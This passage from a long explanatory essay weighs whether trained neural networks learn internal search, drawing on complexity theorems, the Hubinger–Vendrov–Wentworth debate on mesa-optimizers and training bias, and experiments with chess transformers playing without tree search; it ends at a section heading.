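| 1/32 to 2/32 | 00001 | Don't press |
| 2/32 to 3/32 | 00010 | Press |
| 3/32 to 4/32 | 00011 | Don't press |
| ... | ... | ... |
| 31/32 to 1 | 11111 | Don't press |

There are 32 strips with alternating answers. There are 2,048 if the button acts on the tenth place and about 2.1 million if it acts on the twentieth, but a graph of how each action changes the number never has more than three straight pieces.

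Dong and colleagues proved that any policy earning at least 92 percent of the best possible reward still needs a number of pieces that grows exponentially with the place where the button acts. A network with a fixed number of layers can therefore represent such a policy only if its width also grows exponentially.

Planning reduces the storage needed. If a planner uses the rules of the game to look k turns ahead and a stored function to estimate what comes after that, the number of pieces in the function falls by a factor of 2^k. With the button on the twentieth place, planning ten turns ahead reduces the function to 2,048 pieces. However, a simple planner has to try all 1,024 sequences of ten choices, and 1,024 times 2,048 is the original 2.1 million. This planner uses less storage but more time, and it gains overall only if it can avoid trying every sequence.

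This is the strongest formal support for computing answers at run time, because it shows that storing them can be infeasible even when the rules are very short. But it doesn't show that the computation must be a search. Reading the fifth or the twentieth digit takes one line of code. A network that received the digits as separate inputs would need to look at only one of them. A deeper network that received the number itself could repeatedly double it and drop the whole part until the right digit came to the front. None of these methods involves working out what would happen if the player pressed or didn't press. The length of the table also depends heavily on how the world is represented in the network's input, just as the novelty of a chess position depends on what the player treats as a unit.

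Dong and colleagues then checked whether such gaps arise without careful design. They generated 1,000 random worlds whose rules had at most four pieces, and in 8.6 percent of them the best policy had more than 100 pieces. A second generator, designed to make the rules fluctuate more, gave best policies with more than 1,000 pieces in 68.7 percent of cases. In one of these worlds, the best policy had 765 pieces, and a standard learning method didn't come close to matching it, even with 16,384 neurons. Planning three turns ahead brought performance close to that of the best policy. But the network was estimating the value of each action, a function with about 40,000 pieces, so its failure doesn't show that a network of that size couldn't store the policy itself.

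Dong and colleagues did not find this gap on more realistic tasks, when they tested simulated humanoids, a robot hand turning a cube and a robot arm handling objects. With enough training, large networks without planning matched the best known performance on all of these tasks. Adding a planner reduced the training needed but didn't improve the final result.

Later papers measure complexity by the size of the circuit needed to compute something. Zhu, Huang and Russell (2024) proved in *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* that, in a broad class of worlds, small circuits with a fixed number of layers can compute the world's rules, but such circuits must be exponentially large to compute the value of each action. A system might still choose good actions without computing those values, so the result does not show how large a circuit a good policy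 needs.

In *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, Feng and Zhong (2023) construct worlds where the rules are simple but finding the best action is NP-complete. They base these worlds on 3-SAT, a standard hard problem that resembles drawing up a guest list under conditions such as "Ann comes, or Bob stays away, or Carol comes". Each condition mentions three guests, and the list has to satisfy all the conditions. Checking a list is quick, but 30 guests allow about a billion lists. NP-completeness means that a fast method for finding the best action would also solve 3-SAT and thousands of similar problems fast. No such method is known.

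Feng and Zhong's paper also describes worlds that count against the need for search. In these worlds, the rules and the best policy are both simple, but calculating how much reward to expect is as hard as any problem a computer can solve in polynomial time. An agent that chose actions by comparing their expected rewards would have to do this hard calculation, while a simple rule would give the right action directly.

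The broadest results put the fewest restrictions on how a policy is written. *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (2011) allows any circuit that takes in the state and history and outputs an action, and proves that the best policy may still need exponentially more space than the description of the world. Allender, Arora and colleagues (2002) found a family of compactly described worlds whose best policies have no short form of any standard kind. Even much worse policies for these worlds have no such form.

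These theorems rule out a small network that finds the best action in one forward pass, whether it searches or relies on stored rules. Such a network would be a small circuit for the policy, and the theorem shows that no small circuit exists. A short search program could still succeed by running for exponentially many steps, but a forward pass doesn't have that many. The size argument therefore supports run-time computation only over a table or a shallow network, and only when the system that computes can run for more steps than they do.

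### What fits into one forward pass

Theorists have studied how much a transformer can compute in a forward pass by comparing transformers with circuits whose gates switch on when enough of their inputs are on. TC0 is the class of problems that such circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a size that grows at most polynomially with the input. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without written reasoning inside this class.

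*Let Me Think!* (2025) explains that, under standard but unproven assumptions, a transformer of fixed depth and polynomial size cannot decide in general whether two points in a graph are connected, such as the entrance and exit of a maze. Merrill and Sabharwal show in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) that making the transformer wider is not a practical remedy, because the width would probably have to grow faster than any polynomial in the input size.

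They also show that the number of layers only has to grow with the logarithm of the maze's size. A network can combine facts about which points are one step apart to find which are within two steps, then four, then eight. Each round doubles the distance, so ten rounds cover routes of 1,024 steps and twenty cover more than a million. This method determines whether a route exists without trying one route after another, so it would be hard to call it selection. Because the required depth grows so slowly, a network with many layers might handle fairly large mazes. The limit applies to inputs that grow without bound, so we can't use it to predict where a particular network will fail.

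Written reasoning removes the limit because it spreads the computation over many forward passes. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, a 2024 paper by Li and colleagues, presents this result. With no bound on the amount of writing, transformers can simulate any Turing machine, the standard idealized computer that can run any program. In the proofs, the written text keeps track of the machine's state and memory one step at a time. But Merrill and Sabharwal prove that if the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the transformer stays inside TC0.

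The depth limit applies to any computation in a forward pass, so it counts against internal search as much as against stored heuristics. A fixed-depth transformer cannot solve a problem outside TC0 at every size, whether it uses heuristics, search or both. For problems inside TC0, the theorem rules out neither. The limit does weaken step 5, the claim that the search takes place inside the network, because some problems need more serial steps than one forward pass has. Any method that solves them must run over several passes or partly in other software.

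### Hard problems are hard for searchers too

Another argument for step 3 starts from problems that seem to have no shortcut. If no fast method solves them, the argument goes, stored rules can't either, so a system that handles them must be searching.

*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of theorists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300. The problem belongs to the same family as 3-SAT, so a fast method for either would give a fast method for both. Whether a fast method exists is the P versus NP question, which was still open in December 2026, though most theorists expect the answer to be no.

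If they are right, no fast algorithm, including search, solves every case. A search quick enough to finish inside a network must therefore fail on some cases, just as a collection of heuristics must. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) contains a stronger hardness result. For some compactly described worlds, finding a policy close to the best is as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time. Theorists have proved that some of those problems have no polynomial-time solution, so this result doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture. It also applies to every method, including search.

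Hardness in the worst case is also a poor guide to how hard typical problems are. It means that every fast method fails on some inputs, but those inputs could be so rare that nobody meets one. Deciding whether two networks are identical apart from their labels is an example. As *waves hazards and guesses* (2016) describes, existing programs almost always do this extremely well, although nobody has proved that they are fast on every input. László Babai, who found the method with the best theoretical guarantee, has said that his method cannot compete with these programs in practice.

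Someone arguing for inner search might want a more definite result than "no fast method", such as a rate at which the work must grow. Theorists used to get such rates from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It states that for some constant c greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) on formulas with n variables. If c were 0.1, every ten additional variables would double the time. Many other estimates of running time relied on this hypothesis, including some for finding groups of mutual friends.

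The hypothesis was refuted in October 2026, when AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic separately found algorithms that contradict it. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as a polynomial multiplied by 2 to the power of O(n log log n / √log n). That exponent grows more slowly than n, so for any c > 0, the algorithm takes less time than 2^(cn) once n is large enough. The result also refutes a stronger version of the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm with no human input, while producing 14 million tokens (fragments of text). Neither hypothesis can now be used to argue for inner search. P versus NP is unaffected, because the new running times still grow faster than any polynomial.

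The discovery makes no difference for formulas that a computer can store. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the version of OpenAI's algorithm with the stated running time tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version will beat the standard practical method, conflict-driven clause learning. That method tries values for the variables and, whenever they lead to a contradiction, records a rule that prevents the same mistake. It works well on many large formulas, although no known method solves every 3-SAT formula in polynomial time. It is also a search that improves by collecting rules, so it combines what the two sides of the debate describe.

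### Comparison and reuse

The theorems described here constrain what a policy reveals, what an agent remembers, or how large and deep a circuit must be. None of them shows that the run-time computation must compare candidates. The robot at the door needs only a formula, the binary game needs only one digit, and some of Feng and Zhong's worlds have simple policies even though evaluating the options is hard. A proof that comparison is necessary would have to show that every circuit of realistic size that solves the problems does something recognizable as generating and scoring options. It isn't obvious how to state that precisely, because definitions of search differ so much.

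The theorems also don't show that the computation must be a single module that the network reuses for many problems. The number of possible goals does force some reuse. Under the definitions of Richens and colleagues, even a world with two states and two actions has more than 2^256 goals of depth two. No network could hold a separate response to each, so its parts have to serve many goals. The network could share the work through a single general planner, or through many small pieces that each contribute to a large number of answers, as the 60 delivery rules did for a million jobs. The theorems give no reason to expect one arrangement over the other.

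## What training selects: short programs or cheap ones

The theorems about capable agents don't establish which network training would produce. Training might never produce a network that searches, even if such a network would do best on new problems, because gradient descent changes the weights in small steps and only in response to the training problems. One reason to expect search anyway is the diversity argument, and another is that a search procedure is compact.

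### A short recipe for a long policy

Hubinger and colleagues argue that base optimizers are generally biased towards simple networks, so training on a task that requires a very complicated policy pushes towards a compressed version of that policy. A mesa-optimizer is one such version, because its weights only have to specify how to work out an action instead of listing the action for every situation. Chess, Go and shogi have enormous numbers of positions, but a tree search guided by heuristics plays all three games well. Random labels have no pattern to compress, so search would probably not help a network learn them.

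Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a network that trains on a single long maze and has to output a path to the exit. If the path passes 10,000 junctions with two ways out of each, a list of the turns takes 10,000 bits. A program that finds a path through any maze might take only 2,000 (both numbers are illustrative). They point out that a base optimizer that selected for short descriptions might therefore produce a solver for all mazes after training on one. The compactness argument holds even without a diverse environment if the pressure towards short descriptions is strong enough.

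Wentworth suggests that this pressure might come from differences in how many weight settings produce each policy. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights, each with ten possible values. If a policy works whenever 100 of the weights have the right values, the other 900 can vary freely, and one setting in 10^100 produces the policy. If a second policy needs 300 particular values, only one setting in 10^300 produces it. Training is more likely to find the first policy because far more settings produce it. When the training problems also vary, Wentworth expects this bias to favor a few general pieces over many specialized ones.

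### Vendrov's objection

In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Vendrov accepts that training may favor simple networks but doubts that "simple" here means "short to describe". The usual measure of description length is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that does the job, regardless of how long it takes to run. Vendrov thinks the shortest sorting program is probably bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order. But 20 items have about 2.4 × 10^18 possible orders, so a computer making a billion shuffles a second would need about 77 years on average to sort them.

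Vendrov suspects that description length seems natural because programmers' time is usually worth more than computer time. Programmers therefore write short programs. With no limit on computation, the shortest program is usually an explicit search with a simple objective.

A trained network has a fixed amount of computation and memory. Vendrov imagines one with 50 serial steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes for intermediate results. Training adjusts the weights to get the best approximate answer within those limits. If the network uses some of its computation and memory for search, it has less for a better direct policy. For training to select search anyway, a bias towards short descriptions would have to outweigh this loss, and Vendrov doubts that gradient descent has one nearly that strong. He thinks it favors a low L2 norm, which means a small sum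 of squared weights. Developers often encourage this with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step.

In the single maze, a network with room for 10,000 turns can store them, whereas a search might need more serial steps than the network has. But a fixed limit on steps discourages search less than a penalty for every step would. A network that needs only ten of its 50 steps gains nothing by leaving the rest unused, so search is at a disadvantage only when the same layers could do something more useful.

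Hubinger and colleagues had already said that penalizing description length would favor mesa-optimizers and that penalizing running time would disfavor them, because training would then work out heuristics in advance. They also conjectured that the smallest circuit that solves a problem can never be a mesa-optimizer, though they called this speculative. So they and Vendrov largely agree about what each penalty would do, but disagree about which one real training resembles.

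### Wentworth's answer and what it changed

Wentworth's post gave two further reasons to expect general-purpose search. One was that general methods such as problem relaxation can supply the heuristics that make search efficient. The other was that a search that calls itself on smaller problems has a shorter description if one retargetable procedure handles them all.

In a comment on Wentworth's post, Vendrov called the first reason a strong argument for expecting algorithms like A* "despite their computational overhead". It moved him "substantially" towards expecting inner search. He thought the second reason was even stronger, but only for recurrent networks, which, unlike standard transformers at the time, run the same weights repeatedly.

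He still rejected the compactness argument. He reasoned that if most weights were free to vary, developers should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 from 175 billion weights by a factor of ten to 100. In practice they managed perhaps a factor of two before performance dropped dramatically. Lucius Bushnaq replied that a solution with half its directions free already fills a very large region. A free direction can also be a coordinated change to many weights, in which case developers may not be able to remove any individual weight.

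Vendrov had raised a different difficulty under his own post. A network could consist of a single square matrix of weights that multiplies the input. Some matrices lose information about the input, and one could call their behavior simpler. Each of these simpler behaviors takes up more of the weight space than any one behavior that keeps all the information. But a random matrix almost certainly keeps it all, because far more matrices do. Similarly, a searcher could take up more weight space than any single collection of heuristics and still be an unlikely result if enough different collections fit the training data. Wentworth's argument doesn't rule this out, because it compares one policy with another.

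Bushnaq also suggested that low weight norm and short description might be "equivalent-ish". Vendrov said he might change his mind if this were true.

### Small weights in looped and layered networks

Louis, a physicist at Oxford, notes that neural networks seem to follow some kind of Occam's razor, but that "there are many versions of the razor". Recent theorems suggest that which version a network follows depends on whether it can loop.

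Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studies transformers that apply the same block as many times as they need, with a memory that grows as they run. The weights have fixed precision. If the shortest program for a function has K bits, the smallest weight norm that can produce the function grows in proportion to

K / log₂ K

A program of a million bits would need roughly 50,000 non-zero weights of the smallest allowed size. The proof describes a network as a program by listing its non-zero weights, using about log₂ K bits for each weight's position. It stores a program in a network by encoding it in the positions of the non-zero weights in a large, mostly empty table, which holds about the same number of bits per weight.

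Bushnaq's suggestion is close to correct for these networks. But they have no limit on running time, so Vendrov's main objection doesn't apply to them, and bogosort would count as simple. Musat also describes only the best possible solution, without showing that training reaches it. The result doesn't extend easily to Wentworth's argument about weight space, because a very wide looped network with randomly drawn weights almost always has a large norm or never produces any output.

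*Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) studies ResNets, which are layered networks that run once. Each layer adds a correction to the previous layer's result, as in a transformer. Jacot's measure adds up the sizes of the weights, counting those with more effect on the output more heavily. This total roughly tracks the number of elementary logical operations in the smallest circuit that approximates the function. Minimizing the measure guarantees only a circuit no larger than about the square of the smallest possible size, so a function that needs 1,000 operations could end up with a million. The measure also differs from ordinary weight decay, and Jacot has not proved that gradient descent minimizes it.

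According to Jacot, small circuits do worse than short programs mainly on tasks where the program's running time is much greater than its length. Search is often such a task, because it runs a few lines of code many times. A layered network needs a separate copy of those lines for every step.

This changes the maze example. Suppose that the 2,000-bit search program becomes a circuit of 5 million operations, with a separate copy for every step, and that storing one turn takes about one bit in a program or one operation in a circuit.

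| Mazes in training | Stored turns | Search as a program (bits) | Search as a circuit (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 5 million |
| 500 | 5 million | 2,000 | 5 million |
| 10,000 | 100 million | 2,000 | 5 million |

Search has the advantage from the first maze if training favors short programs, but only beyond 500 mazes if training favors small circuits. A circuit has to contain all its stored turns even though each maze uses only a few, so with enough mazes search is smaller. On these numbers, the single-maze argument therefore fails for layered networks, but a version with many mazes holds. That version assumes that the mazes share no shortcuts, which is the case where Vendrov already expected search. If they do share shortcuts, a set of general rules could be smaller than either search or stored turns.

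### What happens in training

Small weights do not guarantee a short description, even in networks that can loop. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) started with small recurrent networks that already performed tasks perfectly, such as predicting strings of correctly matched parentheses. When they optimized these networks further, either with a penalty on large weights or with no penalty, the networks moved away from the perfect solutions. On the parentheses task, an evolutionary search that penalized squared weights turned a 113-bit network into a 1,140-bit one whose test error was 10.7 percent above the optimum. Gradient descent also moved networks away from the perfect solutions on the three tasks where they could use it.

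A penalty on description length kept the perfect network or found a shorter one that was similarly good. But gradient descent can't use this penalty, because the number of bits doesn't change smoothly with the weights. Abudy and colleagues point out that a small weight can hold a lot of information in its later decimal places. Musat's theorem excludes this by fixing the precision. The evidence from Abudy and colleagues comes from very small networks, so it shows mainly that weight decay can fail to preserve a compact solution even when training starts from one.

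There is better evidence that the amount of weight space a solution fills affects what training finds. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, used networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1. They estimated how many of the settings that classify every training image correctly would reach each level of accuracy on new images. The most common level is roughly what random sampling would produce. For one network and a set of handwritten digits, they compared it with gradient descent:

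| Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

With more data, volume accounts for more of the result, though gradient descent still finds unusually good settings. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) adds that solutions made to fit the training data but fail on new data take up much less of the weight space. Urdshals (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, links this volume to how far one can compress a network. These findings support the first half of Wentworth's argument, that training tends to find solutions with more volume. They don't show that a searcher has more volume than heuristics do, since nobody measured a searcher's volume.

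*From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) revisits the connection between volume in weight space and programs. If one weight setting in 2^20 gives nearly the same outputs as a particular network, that network has a description length of 20 bits. An idealized learner that considers every weight setting and favors those that fit the data then has a total prediction error at most 20 bits above the network's own, plus a small tolerance, even if later inputs are unlike earlier ones. But Bushnaq thinks a full equivalence between weights and programs is "likely false" for arbitrary architectures. Proving it even for transformers that write out their reasoning was harder than expected, because the unused weights interfere with the computation.

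### Whether gradient descent can get there

The idealized learner considers every setting at once, whereas gradient descent has to move from one setting to the next. Hubinger and colleagues call the difficulty of finding a particular network its reachability. A mesa-optimizer is reachable only if performance improves along nearly all of some path to it. They note that a large part of a search algorithm may have to be in place before the algorithm improves performance at all.

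The parity problem shows how hard it can be for training to find a compact solution. Suppose 100 switches control a lamp, which is on when an odd number of switches in some hidden group are on. Linear algebra can identify the group from little more than 100 random examples. But a guess that gets one switch wrong predicts the lamp correctly only half the time, the same as a guess that gets 40 wrong, so accuracy doesn't show which guesses are close. In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, an online discussion between Lucius Bushnaq and two others, Kaarel and Dmitry, Dmitry uses this problem to argue that networks don't simply end up with the most compact solution, because each stage has to be a small change to an earlier one. Bushnaq agreed, and described the simpler account as a toy story.

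Search seems easier to learn than parity, because its parts can be useful separately. A network that can score game positions plays better even without looking ahead, and looking one step ahead may help before it can look two steps ahead. Experiments on finding connections in graphs partly support this. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024) found that small transformers can learn the task from the right training data. For each point in the graph, the network keeps a set of points reachable from that point, and each layer enlarges these sets. Larger graphs were harder to learn, and adding parameters didn't help.

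*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simplified transformer with L layers can handle graphs in which no two connected points are more than 3^L steps apart, or 27 steps for three layers. If most training graphs are within this limit, training finds the general algorithm. Graphs beyond the limit push it towards a heuristic that only considers how many connections each point has. When the researchers removed those graphs, standard transformers learned the exact algorithm too. So making training problems harder can favour heuristics over a general method if the problems exceed what the network can compute.

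Shortcuts also affect whether networks learn the task. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reports near-perfect accuracy on grids, where a network can probably assign each point a position and compare positions. The networks struggled on separate chains, which have no such simple layout. The general algorithm that Saparov and colleagues found doesn't compare complete routes. These experiments show that gradient descent can find a general method for one kind of problem, which is much less than general-purpose search.

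Hubinger and colleagues expect recurrence and memory to make search more likely, because a network that can save intermediate results has more time to finish a computation. Vendrov similarly thinks that reusing a search on subproblems mainly helps recurrent networks. The objection may weaken because looped networks are gaining adoption, as Musat notes. Written reasoning provides another kind of loop. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that gradient-based training can teach a transformer to write out a graph search step by step. But if developers supply a search procedure themselves, the network gains less from learning its own.

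Training a network to predict people might also lead it to search. People often optimize, so a network that models them may need optimization machinery, which it could then reuse for its own decisions. Hubinger and colleagues suggested this in 2019, and it seems particularly relevant to language models, which train mostly on human writing. But a network could learn what people usually conclude without reproducing how they reached those conclusions, as in amortized optimization.

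### The comparison with evolution

Evolution also proceeds by local improvements, and it produced people, who can plan. This is some evidence that such a process can produce a system that searches. Hubinger and colleagues use the comparison but caution in a footnote that it is only an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof. A local process may also be able to produce something that finds solutions the process can't find directly. Kaarel's example in the online discussion is the wheel, which is hard for evolution to produce but which people can invent by thinking.

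Evolution selects DNA, and the human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, far too little to specify each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections. This creates pressure towards compact designs, which might favor search. Gradient descent sets every weight directly, so it has no such bottleneck. Hubinger et al. and Vendrov both point out this difference. It makes human evolution weaker evidence about current networks, although both also describe future training methods that might introduce a bottleneck.

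A commenter replied that Vendrov overestimated the bottleneck, and asked what kind of algorithm could match human abilities without searching. Vendrov answered that people may owe their success over other species mainly to language and imitation, which let them accumulate knowledge across generations. He added that AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II well, very likely doesn't evaluate many possibilities before it acts. The commenter thought culture and search were both important, since people can build steam engines without first evolving over generations to be better at building them.

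Building a steam engine was a new problem, and people solved it too quickly for biological evolution to have supplied the answer. It is weaker evidence that each inventor searched extensively, because engineers copied earlier designs and kept the changes that worked. This spread the search over many people and many years, so no single brain had to do all of it.

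## Tests of networks given no search procedure

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought that a "straightforward DQN agent" would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search to play chess well. A DQN agent is a network that scores each available action and learns from the rewards of its own play.

Researchers can test whether a network plays chess well with no tree search around it and, if it does, separately test whether it searches internally. Games and puzzles measure only how well it plays.

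### Chess without a tree search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took positions from 10 million human games on the website Lichess and used the chess engine Stockfish 16, which searches many moves ahead, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each estimate and produced 15.3 billion in total. The researchers then trained transformers with up to 270 million weights to predict these estimates from the position and the move. To play, a program runs the network on every legal move and picks the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

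The largest network solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 chess puzzles, each requiring a whole sequence of correct moves. It could not have done this by memorizing positions, because only 1.33 percent of the puzzle positions were in its training data.

On Lichess, the network reached a blitz (fast chess) rating of 2895 against humans but only 2299 against other programs. On this scale, a player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score about 76 percent. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three possible explanations for the gap: humans resign lost games while programs play on, the two groups rarely meet and so their ratings may not be comparable, or programs punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. They describe 2895 as grandmaster level. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) avoids the word "grandmaster" because online ratings run well above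 over-the-board ratings and nobody has tested these networks in long games.

The network also had some help from a search engine, Stockfish. Every certain win gets the same top score, so the network sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing any of them. When its five best moves all had a predicted winning chance above 99 percent, the program checked this with Stockfish and then played whichever of the five Stockfish ranked highest. Stockfish therefore helped the network finish won games, but not reach winning positions.

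Ruoss and colleagues held a tournament to see how much tree search adds. It included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's design, each playing both with and without its tree search.

| Program | Network names a move directly | Network evaluates each legal move | With tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

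Tree search added at least 440 rating points in both programs, so the version with search would be expected to score about 93 percent against the best version without it. The transformer, at 2299, was 412 points below the version of Stockfish that supplied its training scores. These results strongly support the claim that search helps. But a better network can make up for much of what search adds, since Leela's network without tree search came within 52 points of AlphaZero with it.

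*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer designed around the geometry of the board. The network reached a rating of 2466 when it evaluated each legal move, compared with 2299 for Ruoss and colleagues' network on the same scale. A rating of 2466 is about the same as AlphaZero's with tree search, although those two ratings come from tournaments with different opponents.

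### Selection one move deep

Running a network on every legal move and choosing the best is a form of selection among about 30 candidates, one move deep. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) calls Ruoss and colleagues' method "depth-one search". The strongest version of their player therefore involves some search, although a program outside the network compares the moves.

Ruoss and colleagues also trained small networks to name Stockfish's preferred move directly. These solved 65.7 percent of a smaller set of puzzles, compared with 83.3 percent for networks that scored every legal move. Most of this gap probably comes from the amount of training data, because each position provides about 30 scores but only one best move. Tests with equal amounts of data largely confirmed this.

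Monroe and colleagues' results allow a clearer comparison, because the same network can play either by evaluating each legal move or by naming a move in a single forward pass. Its rating was 2466 with the first method and 2374 with the second, a difference of about 90 points. Even with the second method, the network was stronger than Ruoss and colleagues' best player, and it used less than a fiftieth of the computation per move. Strong play therefore doesn't require a program to compare the legal moves.

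A single pass through the network works less well when the win is many moves away. Miłosz and colleagues tested Monroe and colleagues' network on forced checkmates and counted a puzzle as solved only if every move the network chose kept the forced mate.

| Moves to checkmate | Solved | Estimated chance of a correct first move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 99% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 94% |
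| 4 | 77.2% | 83% |
| 5 | 58.0% | 75% |

Some decline is inevitable, because a longer mate has more moves to get wrong. The last column roughly corrects for this by dividing each success rate by the rate for mates one move shorter. If the position after a correct first move is about as hard as a typical shorter mate, then the first move gets harder to find as the mate gets longer, which is what one would expect of a player that cannot calculate far ahead.

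When the network failed a puzzle, the correct move was its second choice 71 percent of the time. A search that followed the top two moves a few turns ahead could have corrected many of these mistakes.

Miłosz and colleagues then trained the network further by having it play against itself, still without a tree search. Its success on mates in four rose from 77 to 81 percent, but its rating rose by at most about 17 points. Another version, trained only on puzzles, solved 96.8 percent of a large puzzle set, up from 93.9 percent, but its rating fell by about 260 points. Puzzle accuracy is therefore an unreliable guide to how well a network plays whole games.

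These results only partly test the 2019 prediction. Networks with no tree search around them play chess well, so if the prediction is right, something like a tree search must happen inside them. Researchers have found evidence that at least one chess network looks ahead. But these networks differ from the agent in the prediction because they learned from programs that searched. Ruoss and colleagues trained on scores from Stockfish's search, and Monroe and colleagues trained on the moves that Leela considered in its tree search. This is amortized optimization, so most of the searching took place before the networks played any games. A DQN agent would have to learn good moves from its own wins and losses, and these experiments don't show whether it could become as strong without learning to search.

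### Unfamiliar boards

Most chess games soon reach a position that was not in the training data, but these positions are only new arrangements of the usual pieces under the usual rules. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested more unusual positions. They trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict Stockfish's top move in one forward pass, and nothing prevented it from outputting an illegal move. Before training, they removed from the data positions that can arise only after a pawn has promoted to another piece, such as those where White has three queens or two bishops on squares of the same color.

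They then tested the network on several kinds of unfamiliar board, including some from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start of the game. The most extreme boards had two kings, two to four white rooks and up to 15 white knights.

| Positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Familiar positions from games | 100% | 56.3% |
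| Puzzles with unfamiliar sets of pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Too many pieces of one kind | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Two bishops on the same color | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Many knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The legality of the network's moves fell much less than their agreement with Stockfish. How a queen moves depends little on how many other queens there are, so separate rules for each kind of piece still work on most of these boards. All the illegal moves on unfamiliar puzzles involved a pinned piece, one that cannot move because it shields its own king from attack. In those positions legality depends on several pieces at once, a situation similar to the jump near a vase in Ruthenis's platform game. The network made this mistake in only four of the 342 puzzles that contained a pinned piece, so it had mostly learned this interaction as well.

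Agreement with Stockfish is a rougher measure. Puzzles usually have one good move, while an opening position has several, so even a strong player would match Stockfish less often in the opening. On the boards crowded with knights and rooks, White has so much extra material that many moves probably win, so the 2 percent figure may exaggerate how bad the network's moves were.

Whole games are a better test of quality. Mészáros and colleagues entered the network in tournaments of 100 games against each of five weakened versions of Stockfish. They used standard chess, Chess960 and Horde. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no other pieces, and Black wins by capturing all the pawns.

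| Game | Place among six players | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | 3rd | 61% |
| Chess960 | 5th | 36% |
| Horde | 6th | 15% |

In Horde, the network won 31 of 250 games as White and 45 of 250 as Black. (Mészáros and colleagues give 76 wins for Black, but their results table shows that 76 is the total for both colors.) It did slightly better as Black even though Black has the new goal, perhaps partly because capturing pieces is also a good habit in ordinary chess. Black also has a small advantage in Horde.

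Against opponents on Lichess, however, the network had almost the same rating in Chess960 (1571) as in fast standard chess (1550), and a much lower one in Horde (1178). Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on patterns and memorized openings, which are less useful in Chess960, whereas Stockfish searches the same way wherever the pieces start. Their network is much weaker than Ruoss and colleagues', and a stronger one might lose less strength on unfamiliar boards.

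### Search or the right rules?

The network's opponents in Horde had the advantages of search and the correct rules. Ordinary Stockfish cannot play Horde, because Black's goal is no longer checkmate, so Mészáros and colleagues used Fairy-Stockfish, which has the rules of many chess variants built in. The network received no information that the goal had changed, because its input had no place for it. A program that searched for moves toward the old goal would probably have played badly too. The result therefore can't show whether the network lost because it didn't search or because it had the wrong world model and goal.

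Chess960 is a fairer comparison because the goal and nearly all the rules stay the same. Stockfish also played the first ten moves for both sides, so the network did not have to play the unfamiliar opening. The network still fell from third place to fifth. This suggests that search works better on new combinations, although the evidence comes from one weak network.

Another approach is to give a system the rules of a game and compare its play with and without search. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), a language model translates the rules and some sample play into a computer program, which a tree search uses to choose moves. The researchers invented four of the games. According to *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026), this combination outperformed a language model that chose moves directly. Search probably accounts for part of the advantage, but the translation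 into code may also contribute, because it helps the system avoid illegal moves. The 2026 paper also found that such a program can predict random games accurately and still be inadequate for good play, so adding search to a learned world model does not guarantee success, even if the model has passed a test of its accuracy.

### Larger problems with the same rules

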